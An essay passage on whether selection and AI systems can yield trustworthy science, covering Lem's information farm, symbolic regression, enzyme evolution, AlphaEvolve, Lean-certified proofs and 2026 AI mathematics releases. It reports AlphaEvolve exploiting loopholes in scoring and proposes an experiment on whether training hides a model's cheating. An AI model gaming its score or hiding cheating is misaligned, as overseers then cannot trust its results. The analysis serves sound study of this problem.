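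The later stages of the farm test carriers less directly against the world. Second-generation carriers have to match only the first generation, so if all the first-generation carriers shared a mistake, a second-generation carrier would have to copy it to survive. Lem took agreement among survivors as the sign of a finished theory, but a shared fault can also produce agreement. If every carrier in the toy farm had *c* = 1, they would be identical and all wrong after four seconds. Lem could have reduced this danger by sending the finished theory back to the first sieves with new phenomena.

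Another safeguard is to have an expert examine the result. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues bred models of underground rock layers to match the echoes of controlled explosions. The models scored very well on a criterion that geologists normally use, but an expert saw chaotic heaps of rock that nobody experienced with seismic data would accept. The score did not take his knowledge into account. Experts could check Lem's translated theories in the same way, but not the weights of a trained network.

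Testing against the world therefore helps most when people can measure what they want. An astronomer who asks where Jupiter will be next month wants its position, and next month the sieve can measure it. No file of answers exists for a carrier to find beforehand, and a carrier in a tank cannot move the planet to match its prediction. Lem designed the farm for this kind of case, where his trust in results is easiest to defend. That trust is much harder to defend for the regulator of a steel mill or an economy, whose instruments do not record whether people are living well. A regulator can also change what its instruments record. If a machine both forecasts prices and trades in the market, it may come to forecast well by causing the prices it predicted.

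Whether selection gives people what they wanted can be measured, but only separately for each kind of system. A system's makers would need a second judgment of the results that is too slow or expensive to use in selection, such as ratings from experts who examine a sample of the work in full. They would compare these ratings with the score used for selection at several stages, as selection continued and the systems became more capable. If the two rose together, Lem's reliance on results would be reasonable for that job. If the score kept rising while the ratings levelled off or fell, Wiener's warning would apply. The makers could not use the ratings to choose between versions, because versions that satisfied the experts for the wrong reasons would then survive.

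A different experiment could test whether training removes a fault or merely hides it. Researchers could give a model several known ways of cheating, train it against some of them, and count how often it still used the others on tasks it had no reason to think were tests. If those also became rare, training would have weakened the model's general tendency to cheat. If they stayed as common as before, training would have removed only the cheating that somebody had already found.

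## Can science accept results that nobody understands?

An astronomer can check a prediction of Jupiter's position by waiting, and if such predictions keep coming true, she may not care how they were made. Under Lem's definition, a theory had to do little more than make correct predictions (p. 242), and he hoped to automate science on that basis. Scientists usually also want to understand a result, and the history of planetary astronomy shows what they gain from understanding it.

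### What understanding adds to a correct prediction

In 1619 the German astronomer Johannes Kepler published a rule that connects a planet's distance from the Sun with the time it takes to orbit. If *a* is the distance as a multiple of the Earth's and *T* is the period in years, then *T* = √(*a*³). Jupiter's distance is 5.20, which gives the correct period of 11.86 years. Kepler found the rule by comparing numbers, and an information farm like Lem's could in principle have found it too.

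Kepler's rule fails for Jupiter's moon Io. Io is 0.00282 units from Jupiter, so the rule gives a period of 1.3 hours, but Io takes 42.5 hours. Newton's theory of gravity explains the difference: the period also depends on the mass of the central body. The formula becomes *T* = √(*a*³/*M*), where *M* is that mass as a multiple of the Sun's. Io takes about 32.4 times as long as Kepler's rule predicts, so the theory also shows that Jupiter has about 1/1,050 of the Sun's mass. An information farm that had only data on planets would have had no reason to include *M*, which is the same for all of them.

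Understanding also helps people find mistakes, though it can lead them to look in the wrong place. By the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. Le Verrier later blamed an irregularity in Mercury's orbit on another unknown planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. This time the fault was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the irregularity in 1915.

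Newton could not explain why masses attract, but he knew which quantities matter and how the force depends on them. Lem could have replied that this is only a more general way of predicting, and he did want his theories to become more general through competition (p. 266). Whether selection among theories can produce one like Newton's without anyone looking for the reason is partly a practical question, and several existing methods are relevant to it.

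### Programs that breed equations

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, applied it to pendulums and to weights on springs. Their program used evolutionary search to look for quantities, such as energy, that stay constant while a system moves.

Many formulas stay constant for trivial reasons. For example, cos²*x* + sin²*x* is always 1, however the pendulum moves. Schmidt and Lipson therefore required each formula to predict how one measurement changes with another, which cos²*x* + sin²*x* does not do. A weight bouncing on a spring keeps *x*² + *v*² constant, where *x* is its position and *v* its velocity in suitable units. This formula predicts that when *x* is 3 and *v* is 4, *v* falls by about 0.75 for each unit that *x* rises, and the program can compare this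 with the measurements.

The program returned a short list of formulas, from brief and rough to long and accurate, and the researchers chose among them. The program took more than thirty hours to find the law of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, but about eight when the researchers supplied pieces of formulas from simpler systems. Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the program had no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) objected that some of the scoring rules already contained Newton's second law or equivalent equations. If so, the researchers had put order into the search beforehand, as Lem's chemists would have had to do with the first carriers.

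Later work has come closer to Newton's result. In *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on thirty years of data on the motions of the Sun, planets and large moons. Symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law of gravity as the formula for the force, and the method also estimated the bodies' masses. But the researchers had assumed Newton's second and third laws of motion, and they could recognize the correct formula because they already knew it.

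Discovering unknown laws is harder than rediscovering known ones. In 2025 Shojaee and colleagues built LLM-SRBench, a test whose problems a language model could not solve by reciting a famous formula. The best system found the right formula for 31.5 per cent of them. Language models have become much better at mathematics since then, so that figure describes the methods of 2025.

In all this work, nobody traces the search through the formulas it discarded, but the winning formula is readable. A physicist can ask what each term means and when the formula should fail. Lem wanted this kind of product from his farm, though a long formula may still mean nothing to anyone.

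### Breeding enzymes

Directed evolution of proteins resembles Lem's farm more closely in its materials. In 1993 Keqin Chen and Frances Arnold used it to improve subtilisin E, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins but works poorly in the solvent dimethylformamide. They randomly mutated its gene and let bacteria produce the variants on plates containing milk protein and the solvent. Colonies with better variants cleared larger rings in the milk protein, so Chen and Arnold picked those and repeated the process. In 60 per cent dimethylformamide, their final variant was 256 times as efficient as the natural enzyme.

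Chen and Arnold's variant differed from the natural enzyme in ten of its 275 amino acids. There are more than 10³⁰ ways to make ten such changes, so nobody could have tested them all. They kept partial improvements and built on them, a step that Lem's account of information farming leaves out.

The plates worked as sieves, but they tested how well a molecule did a job, whereas Lem's sieves were supposed to test whether a molecule matched a phenomenon. An improved enzyme contains no law of chemistry. Biochemists can read its sequence and often determine its shape, but they may be unable to explain why a change far from where the reaction happens speeds up the reaction.

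For many purposes, it does not matter that nobody understands a result. Merck and Codexis bred an enzyme for making the diabetes drug sitagliptin, and a chemist can measure the purity of every batch without knowing how the enzyme works. Frances Arnold's well-known rule for directed evolution is "you get what you screen for", which is also a warning that an enzyme may fall short in ways the screen does not test.

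### AlphaEvolve and a multiplication saved

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, breeds computer programs. People supply a starting program and a way of scoring its results. Language models read earlier versions with their scores and suggest changes. The system runs the new versions, keeps the good ones and builds on them. Because the suggestions draw on a lot of human code, the search is less blind than one that relies on copying errors. Turing expected something similar when he wrote that an experimenter could think of useful mutations.

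AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A four-by-four matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix of two-by-two matrices, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

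A computer can apply the method repeatedly to larger tables by dividing them into blocks, and the saving then grows:

| Size of the tables | Ordinary method | Strassen | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 64 | 49 | 48 |
| 16 × 16 | 4,096 | 2,401 | 2,304 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 | 282,475,249 | 254,803,968 |

At the largest size shown, the new method needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. It may not run faster, because it also has to add numbers and move them around in memory.

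Anyone can check the method without knowing where it came from. Each of the 48 products multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first table by a weighted sum from the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of those products. Expanding these expressions gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, one for each choice of an entry from the first table, an entry from the second and an entry in the answer. The method is correct if the right 64 coefficients equal 1 and the other 4,032 equal 0. A computer can check this almost instantly.

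Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic had built on the method by transforming it into one that does not need complex numbers. But the list of 48 products does not show why 48 are enough or whether 47 would do. The program that found the list is also readable, but the reasons the language models suggested particular changes remain hidden inside them.

Open successors such as Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve breed programs in a similar way, and all of these systems depend on the score. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring, such as checks that accepted approximate answers. The check of the 48 products has no such loophole, because it is exact and covers every case.

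### How a computer certifies a proof

Most mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases, so nobody can settle them by expanding a finite list of products. Mathematicians prove them instead, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A theorem in Lean is a precise statement, and each step of its proof must follow by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step. It can do this for a proof of any length from any source, just as an arbiter can confirm that every move in a chess game was legal without knowing why the players made it.

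In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues propose formal proof checking as a remedy for the unreliability of language models. A model may make a thousand bad attempts, but the proof checker's kernel rejects them, and nobody has to trust the model to accept a proof that passes.

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. According to Fermat's last theorem, *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. If somebody writes this in Lean but leaves out "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and Lean will accept a proof that the statement is false. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of open problems written in Lean, encourages people to report and correct such mistakes.

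A person who only wants to know whether a machine-checked result is true must therefore read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof. This can save a lot of work. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten such results in a document that runs to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and each result took on average as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces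 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

Somebody has to check the results without a Lean proof by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a wrong sign. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction from it that the other two used. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4 per cent of the release, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because experts had hardly begun to read the rest. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos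 matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Errors do more damage when results build on one another. If a theorem depends on ten unchecked results, each independently 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 per cent. With Lean proofs, the length of the chain hardly matters as long as the kernel works and people have stated the results correctly.

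OpenAI's results can be difficult to read even for specialists. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted called the release the beginning of human understanding, not its completion. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, denied that the release advanced mathematics at all. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*, it called for "a vision of science that centres human understanding".

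### A correct theorem and a different paper

A machine-checked theorem can also come with a paper that doesn't match it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, start with a small example, the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 the expression equals 1, but this product equals −1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but a reader who took the Lean check as approval of the original proof would be mistaken.

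They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI had published a paper and a Lean proof in September. At one point the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs *m* + 5. The Lean code therefore proves something weaker there, by a somewhat different calculation. Hansen doesn't think the mismatch is likely to be fatal. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), he thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

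Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, which Turing showed no program can solve. This limit applies to a general method, so people can still compare one particular paper with its code, as the three of them did.

Mathematicians can be sure of a result without understanding it. They have good reason to believe the Navier–Stokes result, but in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the 166-page paper.

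### The Riemann hypothesis

The most extreme case so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers and worked from an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not affect the outcome. According to ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か*, checks with two other tools showed that the statement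 matched Mathlib's standard definition of the hypothesis.

Those checks address both weaknesses described above, a faulty kernel and a wrong statement, but they do not provide an explanation. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He could still describe the plan, though. In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he traces the proof to an earlier argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov for a related problem.

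Mathematicians can use the theorem before they understand it. Many published proofs begin by assuming that the Riemann hypothesis is true, as Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* notes, and a certified proof removes that assumption from all of them without anyone having to read its 17 million lines. But mathematicians also prize such problems because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, as Terence Tao said in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. They can get that benefit only by studying how the proof works.

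A result from October suggests that a proof that is hard to understand when it appears may not stay that way. OpenAI's release included manuscripts on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis, and people had edited one of them for readability. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that Alexander Dunn, whose earlier work with Maksym Radziwiłł contributed to the argument, believed that manuscript to be correct. Human experts have unpacked the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

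### What philosophers say about opacity

Philosophers had discussed this problem for years in connection with computer simulations. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that is relevant to whether its results should be believed. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know this. The two definitions correspond roughly to Lem's two explanations of why nobody would know how a black box works, which are that nobody needs to know (p. 97) and that nobody can (p. 103).

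One reader would need almost 24 years to read Alpöge's code at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year. A large team could divide the work, so the code may not be essentially opaque to mathematicians as a group, though no member would have surveyed all of it.

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that people can be justified in believing a result without such a survey if a reliable process produced it. Evidence of reliability can come from tests of the program, agreement between different models, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgment. Their account fits proof checkers well. A kernel does one narrow job, always by the same rules, and several teams can write their own and compare them. The account fits a language model or a regulator less well, because each does a much wider range of jobs and success at one is weak evidence of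 success at another.

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to understanding is usually a lack of evidence linking a model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than the model's opacity. Medical research already connects the appearance of moles with skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can contribute to understanding even if nobody can follow its calculation. Such evidence may be missing for a network that predicts diseases from hospital records, and doctors may not know whether its predictions reflect causes of disease or habits of record-keeping.

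Kepler's rule supports part of her argument. Anyone could read it, but it explained nothing until Newton connected it with masses and forces, so transparency alone is not enough. Räz and Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that people's poor understanding of networks still limits what they can understand with them. The mole example shows why this may be right. Dermatologists often put a ruler next to a mole that worries them, and Narla and colleagues (2018) found that their network was more likely to classify a photograph as malignant if it contained a ruler. The medical evidence connects cancer with moles, not with rulers, so people can't know whether it applies to a network until they find out what the network responds to, by looking inside it or by using well-chosen tests.

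In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2025) takes the opposite side, applying the argument from reliability to machine learning. He holds that justification can come from outside an algorithm, including from how people specify, test and maintain it. This is a good answer to anyone who demands an explanation for every output, but it leaves open how people should recognise a reliable algorithm when the next case is unlike those they have tested.

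### Results that people can check and systems they must rely on

Eamon Duede (2023), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that scientists often use an opaque network only to find an idea, which they then justify by other means, so the network's opacity does not weaken the justification. The same is true of a formula, the 48 products and a Lean proof. Each is a finished object that people can examine before they rely on it, and the result of the examination does not depend on how the object was found.

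A regulator such as the brain of Beer's steel mill would keep making new decisions, and checking past ones would not show that the new ones were right. The mill's owners would have to trust the system itself, even in situations that nobody has seen before.

Lean can certify a theorem that a model has proved, but not the model itself. A model that has proved a hundred theorems correctly may still behave badly if given control of a laboratory. Lean also can't certify the company's account of how the model found a proof. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland told *Scientific American* that people should treat claims about single agents solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others can replicate them.

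People can also check a result only if they can see it. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. Until others can examine the proof, they have to rely on the company's claim.

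Engineers can sometimes avoid relying on an opaque system by breeding a readable one. Google used AlphaEvolve to find a rule for assigning jobs to the computers in its data centres, and says the rule recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. The rule acts continuously, as a regulator does, but it is a short piece of code. Engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read it, predict what it would do and correct it.

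### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting doesn't fall clearly on either side of this distinction. A forecast is a definite claim that anyone can check against what happens, and forecasting networks have passed many such checks. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one alongside its physical model. But people in the path of a hurricane can't wait to find out if the forecast was right before deciding whether to leave.

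In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a forecasting network could predict hurricanes stronger than any in its training data. They trained several versions of the network, including one on a full set of past weather data and another on the same data without hurricanes of categories 3 to 5, the strongest. The two were about equally accurate for the world's weather in general, but the version trained without strong hurricanes could not accurately forecast those of category 5. Its general accuracy gave no sign of this weakness.

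The network did better when the researchers removed strong hurricanes from the training data for only one ocean region. It still had some skill with the strongest hurricanes there, apparently because it had learned from similar ones elsewhere. So it could apply what it had learned to a new region, but not to hurricanes stronger than those it had trained on.

A physical model has an advantage here because its equations for air, water and heat also apply to a hurricane stronger than any on record, although it is still an approximation and can be wrong. Forecasters can compare its forecast with the network's before the hurricane arrives, which gives them a partial check. If the two disagree about an unusually strong hurricane, forecasters have a physical reason to doubt the network. If they had bred the network and discarded the physics, as a society that relied only on Lem's farm might, they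 could judge the network only by its past forecasts.

Forecasters could test how much they need to understand a neural network by withholding whole kinds of event from its training, such as the strongest hurricanes or the worst heatwaves, without telling its makers which kinds. They would have much less need to understand networks that regularly did as well as physical models on the withheld events. But if the networks kept failing where the physical models succeeded, a good average record would not be enough to justify an evacuation order.

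Researchers could test whether understanding a proof helps mathematicians solve further problems. They could give one group only the certified statement of a new theorem, give a comparable group the statement and a readable explanation of its proof, and then set both groups the same related problems. If the second group solved many more, the explanation would be worth the years that experts may spend extracting it from the code. If the two groups did equally well, mathematicians would lose little by using the theorem without understanding its proof.
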